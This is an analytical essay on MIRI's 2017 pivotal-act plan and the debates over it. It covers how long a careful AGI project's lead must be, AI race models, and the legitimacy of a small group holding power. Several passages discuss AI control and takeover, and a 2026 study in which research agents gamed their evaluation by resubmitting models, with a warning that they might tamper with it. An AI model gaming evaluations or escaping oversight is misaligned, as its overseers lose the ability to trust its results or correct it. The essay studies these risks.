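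In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai made the same complaint in 2025, that the race would restart the next day. He knew that Yudkowsky had a different task in mind and had kept it secret, but he thought it probably had similar problems. Outsiders can't check that, which leaves a central gap in the 2017 plan. MIRI argued that a limited AGI could do enough, but it never published a specific act that outsiders could examine and find sufficient.

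Yudkowsky thought the act must be large because weak ones don't work. In *AGI Ruin*, he pointed out that nobody had named a "pivotal weak act", something an AGI could do while too weak to be dangerous that would still stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. It would also have to be something people can't already do without AGI, or there would be no reason to wait. He saw no reason to expect that such an act exists. Preventing every company and government on Earth from building something they want to build takes a great deal of power, and an AGI with that much power isn't safe merely because it is limited.

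According to Arbital, it is easy to build an AI that is perfectly safe but useless for any pivotal act. Its examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The hard part is finding a pivotal act where limiting the AI to little more than that act makes it much safer to build. Most of the interesting candidates turn out to need general intelligence.

This is a good reason for pessimism but not a proof. An AI could be far better than people at one kind of engineering and harmless at everything else, which is the hope behind Arbital's brain-scanning example. The failure to find a weak act is also little evidence that none exists unless people have searched thoroughly. A defender of pivotal acts admitted in 2022 that there "just hasn't been very much serious analysis and debate" about the possible routes, and many of the people who thought about them were unwilling to do so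 in public.

### A single veto

In his November 2017 document, Yudkowsky described what the world would look like if a project found an act that would end the danger and carried it out.

The first task-directed AGI would be far weaker than a superintelligence, because its builders would have given up capability to keep it understandable and sharply limited its ability to modify itself. They would barely be able to run it without creating an unaligned superintelligence, inside the system or outside it. Keeping it safe would require major, ongoing supervision.

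Such an AGI could not defend itself or anyone else against a superintelligence, so its operators would have to prevent one from ever being built. They would have to monitor any other AGI closely, because discreet surveillance that left other projects free to do as they liked would not be enough. The monitoring would have to be so close that, if the operators approved of what the other AGI's owners wanted, it would be simpler and safer to do the job with the original AGI. All superhuman science and engineering would then go through one group of people who could refuse it. Yudkowsky thought the same would be true if other groups were allowed AGIs under very tight monitoring, since a single authority would still need the power to stop anything that might destroy the world.

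On this account, "ending the acute risk period" is more like guard duty than a single event, and it lasts as long as someone could still build an uncontrolled superintelligence. The operators could also veto the ways out of this situation, since uploading people, enhancing human intelligence and building a better AGI to carry out CEV would all need their permission. If they refused, Yudkowsky wrote, almost everything valuable about the long-run future could be permanently lost.

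He worried as much about a popular decision as about a tyrannical one. One person might decide, or a majority might vote, that emulated people aren't real people, which could leave 99.9 per cent of the thinking beings in the universe without civil rights. He thought that was plausibly much worse than human extinction. He also thought it was self-defeating to argue from democratic legitimacy for a process that left almost nobody able to vote.

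This explains why MIRI put trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good among its conditions for an adequate project. If the project turned out badly, it would be harder to replace than most companies, because anyone trying to replace it would have to overcome the only AGI in the world.

The arrangement depends heavily on how long the first AGI stays weak. If its operators could build a stronger system that protected the world without constant supervision, the bottleneck might last only a few years, though the operators would also decide whether to build that system.

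### Would the plan start a fight?

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) objected that the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. He was writing about projects that intend to shut down all their rivals by force, by hacking their computers, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, running mass media campaigns against them or threatening to do such things.

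He asked readers to imagine hiring for such a project. Its staff would have to tolerate a hostile stance toward everyone else, which would make other institutions unwilling to cooperate. As the team grew and people came and went, its members would begin to suspect one another of losing commitment to the plan. If they ever got a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could shut them down. Rivals would hear of this intention from former employees, fear for their own safety and take more risks to reach AGI first.

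Critch accepted most of the argument for pivotal acts. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI did nothing to stop other projects, one of them would eventually build an unsafe one. But he denied that the first group had to stop them itself. He argued that a company would probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI, and could show them to influential, neutral outsiders, who would then help bring in regulation. He thought humanity should develop ways to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he didn't want AGI companies to plan this.

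Wentworth replied with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The world had seen frightening demonstrations and had ideas for regulation, but it had not banned the research. He argued that this should have been the easier case, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and nobody stands to make a fortune from it.

Wentworth also thought Critch had listed problems with acting alone without showing that getting all the major governments to act together would be any easier. Critch answered that Wentworth was ignoring the fear and panic that a project planning such an act would cause in other labs beforehand. Wentworth understood the argument but still believed that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after accounting for how others would react to the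 intention.

Wentworth and Critch both had a point, but neither had much evidence. Wentworth's two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100, so if a lone project had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, governments would have at most a 0.05 per cent chance. One failure to ban a kind of research is too little evidence for that number. Critch gave good reasons to expect harm but no way to tell how much.

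In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposed instead that many people and institutions could turn the world toward safety through many acts. This takes more coordination than a single act, but he expected it to be more practical and to involve less extreme risks. One possible result was an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a distributed network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that would shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI agents.

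Yudkowsky responded, in the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, by asking who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary, and that it is easy to make a plan sound milder by leaving it vague. His criticism of the emitters example is fair, because spreading the decision among many institutions doesn't remove the need to coerce those who refuse, though it may make the coercion easier to accept.

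Another defender of pivotal acts argued that extra procedures might make one careful AGI project less likely to cause a disaster but leave the world more likely to suffer one, because a careless project would build AGI first. The commenter compared this to the early days of COVID-19, when American regulators held back tests, which reduced the harm that faulty tests could do but increased the harm from the disease. The commenter expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first group learning how to build one, unless someone did something decisive. The commenter liked the idea of using AGI to run thousands of fast copies of the best human thinkers, who could monitor AI projects everywhere and intervene without mass destruction of property.

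The central question in the dispute with Critch is whether AI becomes alarming well before it can destroy the world. A gap of several years would give outsiders time to see demonstrations, argue and pass laws. If the gap is only months, the coordination Critch wants has to be in place before AI becomes alarming, based on evidence that most people would find unconvincing.

### Could many small improvements be enough?

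In June 2022, Paul Christiano published a reply to *AGI Ruin* that called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argued that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in several ways at once. They could speed up alignment research and produce convincing evidence of the risk. They could also use up what he called "free energy", the openings that a misaligned AI would need for explosive growth. For example, they might fix security holes it would have exploited, or take the profitable work it would have used to gain resources. None of these contributions has to be decisive for the total risk to fall a great deal.

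Dewey's model shows what this argument needs. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent a year. If it stays there, humanity has about a 4 per cent chance of lasting thirty years. If it starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the chance of surviving for ever is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

The figures are made up, but the principle is sound. Survival requires the risk to fall fast enough that the remaining dangers add up to a limited total. Many modest improvements could achieve that without any single event that ends the risk.

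Arbital's definition of a pivotal act excludes anything that is one contribution among many, which makes a gradual process easy to overlook. A critic in the discussion of Critch's second post gave the example of a process with an 80 per cent chance each year of getting another 20 per cent of AI developers to take safety seriously. No single step would be pivotal, but after several years the process might matter more than most heroic acts. The critic thought deliberately planned pivotal acts had perhaps a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being the solution.

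Christiano's picture depends on progress being fairly continuous. If AI improves in many small steps, most of the world's powerful systems will be about equally capable at any given time, and the aligned ones can restrain the others. But if one project can go from unremarkable to overwhelming in a few weeks, its system will face no comparable opposition, and an earlier steady fall in the yearly risk will not have protected anyone. Soares said in 2015 that he "fairly strongly" expected such a fast takeoff. He thought it would be hard to build an AI that was better than humans at designing AI, and could change its own software and obtain new hardware, without it rapidly improving itself.

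Seven years later, the defender of pivotal acts argued from human evolution that an AI's ability could jump. Human brains didn't evolve specifically for physics or chemistry. They became good at modelling everyday physical surroundings, and this ability turned out to work for every science at once. An AI might make a similar leap when it acquired the same general skills of forming hypotheses, planning experiments and noticing anomalies. The critic replied that people on both sides were reasoning about machines that didn't exist, and that their arguments tended to follow the intuitions about continuity they had started with.

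RAND, the American research organisation, describes a similar disagreement about what happens after someone gets AGI. On one view, rivals invest and imitate until the leader loses its advantage, as has generally happened with other technologies. On the other, AGI could let the leader make its advantage permanent. Christiano's gradual route fits the first view more easily. A pivotal act needs something like the second, because a short-lived lead can't protect anyone for long. RAND complains that people on both sides often rely on intuition and have no shared method for telling a temporary gain from a self-reinforcing one.

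The two sides also disagree about humanity's chances by default. Someone who puts them at 5 per cent has reason to try a dangerous plan with a 20 per cent chance of success, but someone who puts them at 80 per cent would be reckless to try it. The defender disliked describing a pivotal act as a gamble, and compared it to the one key that fits a particular lock. That comparison won't persuade someone who doubts that a pivotal act is needed.

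### Who gave them the right?

If the plan worked exactly as Yudkowsky described, a small group that nobody had chosen would hold power over everyone else. Christiano also argued that a lab strong enough to restrict powerful computers worldwide would be strong enough to dictate a new world order, and that existing states would be correct to see it as a threat to their existence. He thought anyone who preferred this route to ordinary political influence would need to be very confident that such influence was bound to fail.

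MIRI's staff knew that AGI could strengthen a tyranny. During Soares's session in 2015, a reader asked whether a totalitarian regime might seize an AGI that MIRI had helped to make safe. The answer was that it might, but that an AI that resists misuse by its operators may also resist their attempts to correct a mistake in it. A task-directed AGI is meant to accept correction, so preventing misuse is mostly up to the people in charge.

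Dai pressed the point in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. One of his opponents had said that if researchers had a real solution, had checked it repeatedly, and had gone through "a sane and moral process to work out governance", they should probably go ahead, even with something like burning the chips. Dai asked what that process was and whether anyone had ever written it down. He didn't see how a plan that relied on speed and secrecy could have one. Secrecy also weakens the checking. Cryptographers have found false assumptions in published security proofs for widely used systems, even after the proofs had been open to the whole field for years. A small closed team working on a harder problem would be less likely to catch such an error.

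The opponent accepted that governance, public distrust and extreme concentration of power were very serious concerns, but did not think they would always be decisive. The opponent thought nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was going to build it anyway, it might be right for a group with a truly aligned design to build it first. Dai objected that people are biased toward thinking of themselves as careful and of others as reckless, so every developer will believe this rule applies to them.

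An international project would be the obvious way to get more legitimacy. Another participant in the 2025 discussion imagined a CERN for AI, modeled on the particle physics laboratory that European countries run jointly. This participant granted that it would be procedurally fairer but did not expect better results. Its key staff would probably still end up able to seize enormous power, and it would probably still expose the whole world to a risk that most people didn't want to take. If it waited for everyone's consent, someone else would build AGI in the meantime. In 2017, Yudkowsky was even more pessimistic about governments, and thought that an aligned AGI under the likely leadership of a global project could cause suffering on an enormous scale.

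In a more recent thread about Dai's criticism, one participant described how this looked from outside, saying that MIRI had kept its research closed, had trusted nobody else to build superintelligence, and had wanted to finish with an act that would probably disempower some governments. An advocate of technical research answered that trying to solve alignment as fast as possible is different from trying to beat other people to it, and that even a nearly ideal system of governance only gives researchers more time to find the solution they will eventually need. That is a good argument for doing the research, but it doesn't show that whoever finishes it has the authority to use the result on everybody else.

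How much legitimacy should matter depends partly on how much time there is. If a careful project is several years ahead and AI is improving slowly, its leaders can show governments what they have, submit to outside control and ask for permission before they act. But if the nearest reckless competitor is only three months behind, by the time they get an answer it may be too late for acting to help. The 2017 plan was designed for the second situation, and it is least useful to people who would rather prevent that situation from arising.

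## Why would the leading project need a lead, and how long a one?

MIRI's 2017 account needs the careful project to be ahead because care takes time. If making an AGI safe adds two years to the work and a careless rival is only one year behind, the rival finishes first and the precautions protect nobody. The condition is

lead time > alignment delay.

Lead time is how far the leading project is ahead of the next one able to build AGI. It must cover the alignment delay, which is the extra development time that an aligned AGI takes compared with one built by cutting every corner. Strictly, it must also cover the time it takes to carry out the pivotal act. MIRI gave no figure for the lead in its fundraiser post, but its staff had written down some numbers earlier that year.

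### How much time does alignment add?

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, compared two projects with the same ideas about AGI and similar computing power. One cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence with no limits on it. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 per cent. He claimed that the careful project would normally take at least 50 per cent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the careless build takes T years, the delay is therefore at least

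min(T/2, 2) years.

If a careless build would take two years, the delay is at least one year, and if it would take four years or more, the delay is at least two. These minimums are for a project that might accept almost a 75 per cent chance of failure, so a project that wanted better odds would presumably need longer.

Yudkowsky measured the lead in serial time, meaning time on the calendar. Hiring more people shortens only the tasks that can be done in parallel. If each test depends on the result of the previous one, even a project with a thousand engineers has to wait for each result before starting the next test.

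Yudkowsky supported the estimate with examples from other kinds of engineering. A space probe needs extraordinary checking because nobody can repair it after launch. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects, at about 100 times the usual cost per line. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, had to keep their code smaller than that of some Linux projects, and he guessed that checking it added a lot more than 50 per cent to the time each feature took. These examples show that high reliability is expensive, but they are weaker evidence that it takes much longer, because a hundredfold cost might pay for many reviewers working at once, and he cited no measurements of how long the projects took.

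His other argument was that a team with an incomplete understanding of its system can't know in advance which part will fail, so it has to over-engineer everything, which takes time. Nobody could strengthen just the O-rings on the Space Shuttle without knowing that they were the problem. The team has to build tools for watching the system's reasoning, and perhaps a separate AI to inspect the first one. It can't rent computers from a cloud company that it doesn't trust with the code. If people must approve every major step, the system can go no faster than they do. Careful programmers also have to build by hand much of what a careless project's AGI could gain by improving itself.

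Soares's *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list he wrote in July 2017 and published later, gives more concrete cases. He imagined a company called DeepAI that could, if it were reckless, have its system recursively improving itself within a year. Its staff then discover one problem after another:

- They want an alarm that goes off when the system thinks about forbidden subjects, but they can't read its thoughts well enough to build one.
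- They stop it from thinking about ways to deceive people, and it loses the ability to ask its programmers clarifying questions.
- They stop it from thinking hard about geopolitics, and it can't think at all, because some other part of the system had been using such thoughts to manage an internal resource.
- They realise that their planned pivotal act requires a detailed understanding of human psychology, decide that this is unsafe, and have to rebuild the system for a different act.

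Soares expected such repairs to take months. Three of them at four months each would use up a one-year lead. When he published the list, he warned that it was narrow and that the real difficulty would come earlier. He expected developers to have a mass of numbers they barely understood and tools that showed them glimpses of a system trying to kill everyone, but no idea how to change it. In that case, nobody could say how long the delay would be, and even a very long lead might not be enough.

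### The figures from November 2017

In his document on adequate projects, Yudkowsky wrote that a good project would need enough computing power, skilled people and private insights to be at least a year ahead of less cautious competitors. He called a two-year lead "adequate", provided that competitors could not obviously catch up by concentrating on the same goal. He thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate, and believed that its co-founder Demis Hassabis had been trying to build such a lead until Elon Musk started "an openness fad and an arms race".

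He put ten or more extra years in a category he labelled "unrealistic". A project with that much time could choose the more transparent design whenever it had to trade transparency against capability. But it would have to be a single global effort with far more computing power and researchers than anyone else, and something would have to keep other projects from starting.

These figures fit his February estimate of the delay, but they don't confirm it, because both came from the same person. They also leave little room for error. A two-year lead only just meets the two-year minimum for a long build, and a one-year lead would satisfy the condition only if the careless build took less than two years.

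Yudkowsky expected the last stretch to be especially dangerous because he thought the leading project would unavoidably spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet align well enough for even a minimal pivotal act. During that year, anyone who had the code, including someone who stole it, could remove the safeguards, give up transparency for capability, run the system at full power and destroy the world immediately.

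If the code leaked, the thief would have almost no development left to do. Yudkowsky thought that if several governments or commercial spies obtained it, at least one would misjudge the danger, and each would fear what the others might do with it. A leak of the main ideas and design lessons could lead to the same result more slowly, because he expected that a rival who had them could build a world-destroying AGI with "10% as much labor" and in less time. He therefore included secrecy and security among his requirements for an adequate project.

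### A worked example

Suppose a careless build takes four years and a careful one takes six. If the careful project starts now and a careless rival starts a year later, the rival finishes five years from now, one year before the careful project. Building carefully adds two years, so the one-year lead is a year too short.

| Alignment delay | Rival starts | Careful project finishes | Rival finishes | Result for the careful project |
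|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year later | Year 6 | Year 5 | Loses by 1 year |
| 1 year | 1 year later | Year 5 | Year 5 | Tie |
| 6 months | 1 year later | Year 4.5 | Year 5 | Wins by 6 months |
| 2 years | 3 years later | Year 6 | Year 7 | Wins by 1 year |
| 2 years, but its ideas leak at year 5 | 3 years later | Year 6 | Year 5.4 or earlier | Loses by at least 7 months |

The last row uses Yudkowsky's 10 per cent and assumes that the time shrinks as much as the labour, so that a four-year build takes about five months. This assumption favours the rival, because a tenth of the labour rarely means a tenth of the time. Under it, even a group that had done nothing before the leak would finish before the careful project, so the original three-year lead would no longer matter. The careful project would have to keep its ideas secret until about five months before it finished. If the code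 leaked, the rival might need only days to finish.

Taking a year off the delay helps exactly as much as adding a year to the lead. MIRI intended its research to shorten the delay by helping developers choose designs that are easier to align.

### How much safety will competitors give up?

The example assumes that only the rival is careless, but a leader under pressure may cut corners too. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how much care competing teams would choose to take.

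There are n teams, each with a random capability between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

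Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival win. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has now added ε to the risk of disaster. It has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss:

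se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams choose only 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends directly on its lead. Let Δ be the difference in capability between the best team and the second best. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to set its own safety below s − Δ, so winning would be worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

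s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition. If enmity (e) is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, its safety level can be no higher than 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise that limit to 0.6. So even a project that is certain to win may have to take large risks to stay ahead.

With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster:

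| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make disaster more likely. When capabilities are public, the leader is likely to have a closer competitor if there are more teams. When teams know nothing about capabilities, each extra team makes the others less likely to win with a safe design, so they have less to lose by cutting corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, and reducing enmity through trust and shared aims.

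Information also increases the danger in these examples. A team that knows a rival is close has a definite reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing must consider that it may already be far ahead. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

Extra teams can reduce the risk of disaster if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

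Nobody has measured μ or e, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also reduces the race to a single choice of safety level, so teams can't learn or change their minds along the way. Its most useful result for the 2017 plan is that a small lead can make even the leader reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that pressure from competitors reduces safety. But its race was short and highly simplified, and its main findings came from analyses the researchers had not preregistered.

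### Secrecy and shared research

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A laboratory that speeds up improves its own chance of commercial leadership but bears only part of the extra risk. In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit.

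Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model to reproduce it. The scenario also assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The 69 months therefore follows from those assumptions and is not an estimate of what real companies would do. The model does show that a leader can't easily slow the race by setting an example. When one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. RAND's model of the race similarly suggests that incentives will keep favouring speed until countries and companies can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

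Gan found that complete openness would slow the laboratories to the coordinated pace. The apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues arises because the two models deal with different kinds of information. In the 2013 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but can't copy them. In Gan's, every laboratory publishes its capability research immediately, so none can gain a lead.

This complicates MIRI's 2017 plan, because secrecy protects the careful project's lead but also preserves the prize that makes others race, while openness removes both. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, as Gan acknowledged, so partial openness could help careless rivals without ending the race. Yudkowsky's preference for secrecy makes sense if at least one serious competitor would ignore any agreement to slow down. If all of them would keep to an enforceable agreement, there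 would be less need for any project to have a lead.

### Could AI shorten the delay?

A lead of a few months would be enough if alignment took only a few weeks longer. In Gan's model, a laboratory that cuts its capability research from 50 to 25 per cent of its computing power takes 22.1 months instead of 18, because its total computing power keeps growing. It could therefore use a quarter of its computing power for safety work with a delay of only about four months. But this counts only the delay from diverting computers. If the staff have to stop and redesign the system, as Soares expected, extra chips may not help.

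A more ambitious hope is that AI will do the alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could already do some of it. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8.

The researchers chose ten known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and used it on a small language model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests of that failure. A method received credit only if it improved the model's results on every test.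 Agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the tests, and the researchers excluded methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the leading method also raised the model's score on a test that the agents had not tried to improve. Chen and colleagues also applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to develop their own methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human proposal for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents benefited from luck because their best score came from about 150 attempts.

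Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model work on a slightly stronger one, which is closer to what a leading project would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The early version ended with an alignment score of 65 per cent, while the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The early version had already received some alignment-related training before Sonnet began, so its score does not reflect Sonnet's work alone.

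People already know how to measure all of these failures. If nobody has noticed a failure, there is no test score for the agents to improve. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They caught agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance, and they warned that an AI more intent on high scores might tamper with the evaluation. They also thought alignment might improve more slowly than capability. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only during tasks that last for days, so testing a method would take much longer.

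A simple calculation shows what this means for the lead. If AI can do a fraction p of the alignment work k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, a delay D becomes

D × (1 − p + p/k).

If the delay is 24 months and AI does half the work ten times faster, the delay falls to about 13 months. Even faster AI could not cut it below 12 months, the time the other half takes. If AI does nine-tenths of the work ten times faster, the delay falls to about four and a half months. As AI gets faster, the length of the delay soon depends more on how much of the work AI can't do than on how quickly it does the rest.

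The careless rival may also have AI researchers. If all the remaining work on both sides goes ten times faster, the two-year delay in the example shrinks to about ten weeks, but the one-year lead shrinks to about five weeks, and the rival still wins. The careful project benefits only if AI speeds up alignment more than everything else, which is why the possibility that alignment improves more slowly is so important.

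Soares had considered a version of this idea in 2017. In one of his examples, the AI can repair its own flaws, but only if its developers let it modify itself without restriction, in ways too fast or too obscure for people to review. Enabling it to make repairs safely requires another major redesign. He also compared fixing symptoms to whack-a-mole. If developers keep removing whatever their detectors find, the detectors will eventually find nothing, and the system may still be dangerous.

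The first objection doesn't apply well to the 2026 experiment. The agents trained other models rather than themselves, a monitor checked their code, and they had to describe each method in a form people could read. Whack-a-mole is a more serious worry. The methods were also tried on tests that the agents had not been working to improve scores on, which gives some protection, since a method that only hid symptoms on familiar tests should have done worse on new ones. But those tests still measured the same known failure. The experiment gives good reason to expect AI to shorten the routine part of the delay, but MIRI's estimates were mostly about problems that developers would not recognise until they met them.

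### Was it a mistake to try to win?

The lead matters only if a careful project should be trying to get to AGI first. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai argued that MIRI's plan of around 2013 to build a world-altering Friendly AI was a mistake on the evidence available at the time. He expected its defenders to say that nobody then knew how hard alignment would be, so the plan was worth trying in case alignment turned out to be easy. He gave five objections that don't depend on how hard alignment is.

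His first objection was that MIRI was relying on its own new and disputed ideas about the nature of morality, which could be wrong even if the engineering was easy. His second was that a small team could never be confident enough that it had found every hidden safety problem. A sensible team would therefore refuse to launch its AI, which would make the plan pointless, and a team that launched anyway would be reckless.

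Two more objections were that success would give power to a small group, and that most people would not have trusted MIRI with it. Both also apply to pivotal acts in general. Dai's last objection was that the plan predictably inspired others to join the race and made it harder for people calling for a pause to get attention or money. As evidence, he cited an article according to which Shane Legg learned about the idea of AGI from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel.

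The objection about hidden problems bears most directly on the lead. More time lets a team run more tests, but it can't reveal a kind of problem that nobody on the team would think to test for. Outside reviewers might notice it, but showing them the system makes a leak more likely, and a leak could destroy the lead. A team can still learn something by trying and then stopping, so Dai's choice between pointless and reckless is too narrow. One participant in the discussion recalled that Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2013 race model, had predicted that a small team might be able to abandon work it could not show to be safe. The participant thought MIRI had later done roughly that.

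Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote the main reply to Dai and described it as about a quarter devil's advocacy. He pointed out that trying to build a Friendly AI and warning people about AI are separate decisions. Legg's story shows how publicity can speed up a race, but Yudkowsky could have given talks and made introductions without MIRI trying to build anything. Byrnes doubted that the plan to build had much effect. He guessed that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail to build powerful AI and did not found DeepMind to beat it.

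Byrnes also argued that listing the plan's faults was not enough to refute it. As he understood it, the argument for the plan had always been that it was very bad but every other plan was worse, so Dai had to compare it with a feasible alternative.

Dai had suggested an alternative as early as 2004, when he proposed that MIRI put more of its resources into publicising the dangers of AI and studying ways to increase human intelligence. He later proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people of exceptional ability, and trying to delay AI until they had grown up and could work on alignment. Byrnes replied that the geniuses alive today have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so the obvious expectation is that more of them would speed up both. The proposal therefore depends on holding AI back for decades, until the new generation can help. Otherwise, the extra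 geniuses might only bring dangerous AI sooner. Byrnes understood Yudkowsky to believe that the world could delay AI by perhaps a decade or two at most, after which it would still need another plan.

Byrnes was right that a bad plan can be the best one available, but Dai's last objection implies that working on one plan can make another less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a global pause has a 10 per cent chance of happening and that a prominent effort to win the race cuts this to 5. If a pause would have been enough for survival, the effort has to add at least 5 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival just to make up for the lost chance of a pause. Neither Dai nor Byrnes estimated the size of this effect. A project adds very little if its lead is shorter than the extra time it spends on alignment, because a careless rival will finish first.

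MIRI's 2017 plan differs somewhat from the one Dai attacked. It calls for a task AGI, which someone else would build with MIRI as an adviser. One participant believed that MIRI had deliberately switched to a task AGI from a sovereign AI in about 2016. Dai's post originally said that MIRI's earlier plan was to take over the world with a Friendly AI, but he softened this after other participants objected.

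Dai's objections to a small team at MIRI deciding whether to launch are much weaker if the team only advises, and apply instead to whichever developer takes the advice. One participant in the discussion still thought it was worth publishing what a leading laboratory should do if a race forced it to build AGI, although he considered the whole thing terribly reckless and saw no laboratory on track to do it with any confidence.

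Advice can also make a race worse. Byrnes had mixed feelings about the effect of Yudkowsky's warnings, which he thought had probably brought AGI closer by drawing attention to it but had also helped create the field of alignment research. Technical advice carries a similar risk, because careless developers can also use any alignment discovery that makes AI more capable. An adviser can help shorten the alignment delay, but the developer decides whether to use its lead for safety.

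## What kind of project was needed, and does one exist in 2026?

Yudkowsky had been complaining that people who wanted to work on AGI for the common good had no project to join. In 2017 an AI researcher asked him what a good AGI project would look like, and he answered informally in a document on operational adequacy. He listed six requirements: trustworthy command, research closure (keeping discoveries secret), strong security, commitment to the common good, an alignment mindset, and enough resources to stay ahead.

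Yudkowsky graded each of them on a four-step scale: "token", "improving", "adequate" and "excellent". On security, a token effort keeps random people from wandering through the building, and an improving one keeps someone's little brother from stealing the code. He included the lower grades because the researcher wanted to know what minimal performance would be, though he tended to see projects as either adequate or not.

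His picture of the odds helps explain why partial progress impressed him so little. He wrote of a "logistic success curve", which has the shape of a flattened S. If x stands for how well prepared a project is, its chance of success on such a curve is

1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Moving x from −2 to 0 raises the chance from 12 to 50 per cent, but the same improvement from −8 to −6 raises it only from 0.03 to 0.25 per cent. These values are illustrative, since Yudkowsky put no numbers on any project. But if every developer is near the bottom of the curve, as he believed, a company can become much more careful than its rivals and still have almost no chance.

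Merging two projects doesn't necessarily combine their strengths, either. Yudkowsky thought that if a project with adequate secrecy merged with one graded "improving", the result would only be "improving", because the closed part would become a silo inside an open organisation. Likewise, if only one partner screens its employees, the merged company will employ unscreened people. Armstrong and colleagues had recommended mergers to make a race less dangerous. On Yudkowsky's account, a merger could lengthen a project's lead but weaken the secrecy that protects it.

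### What Yudkowsky thought of DeepMind and OpenAI

In November 2017, Yudkowsky thought DeepMind was the better placed of the two main candidates. He guessed that it "might be possible to save the Earth" if DeepMind closed off part of its research, secured it properly, put trustworthy people in charge of it and somehow acquired an alignment mindset there.

He placed OpenAI further behind on several of the six requirements. He thought it was doing significantly better safety research than DeepMind, but as far as he knew, none of it applied to serious AGI. He thought both companies were still very weak on alignment mindset, and he couldn't tell which needed the smaller miracle. If he had had a lot of money and wanted to create a serious contender from OpenAI, he would have founded a separate organisation with the researchers who could pass screening. Former OpenAI staff later founded Anthropic,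 which makes the Claude models.

These are one man's judgements from nine years ago, and he gave little evidence for them. His standards are more useful now than those judgements, because outsiders can compare several of the standards with what developers have published since.

### Who gives the orders, and for whose benefit?

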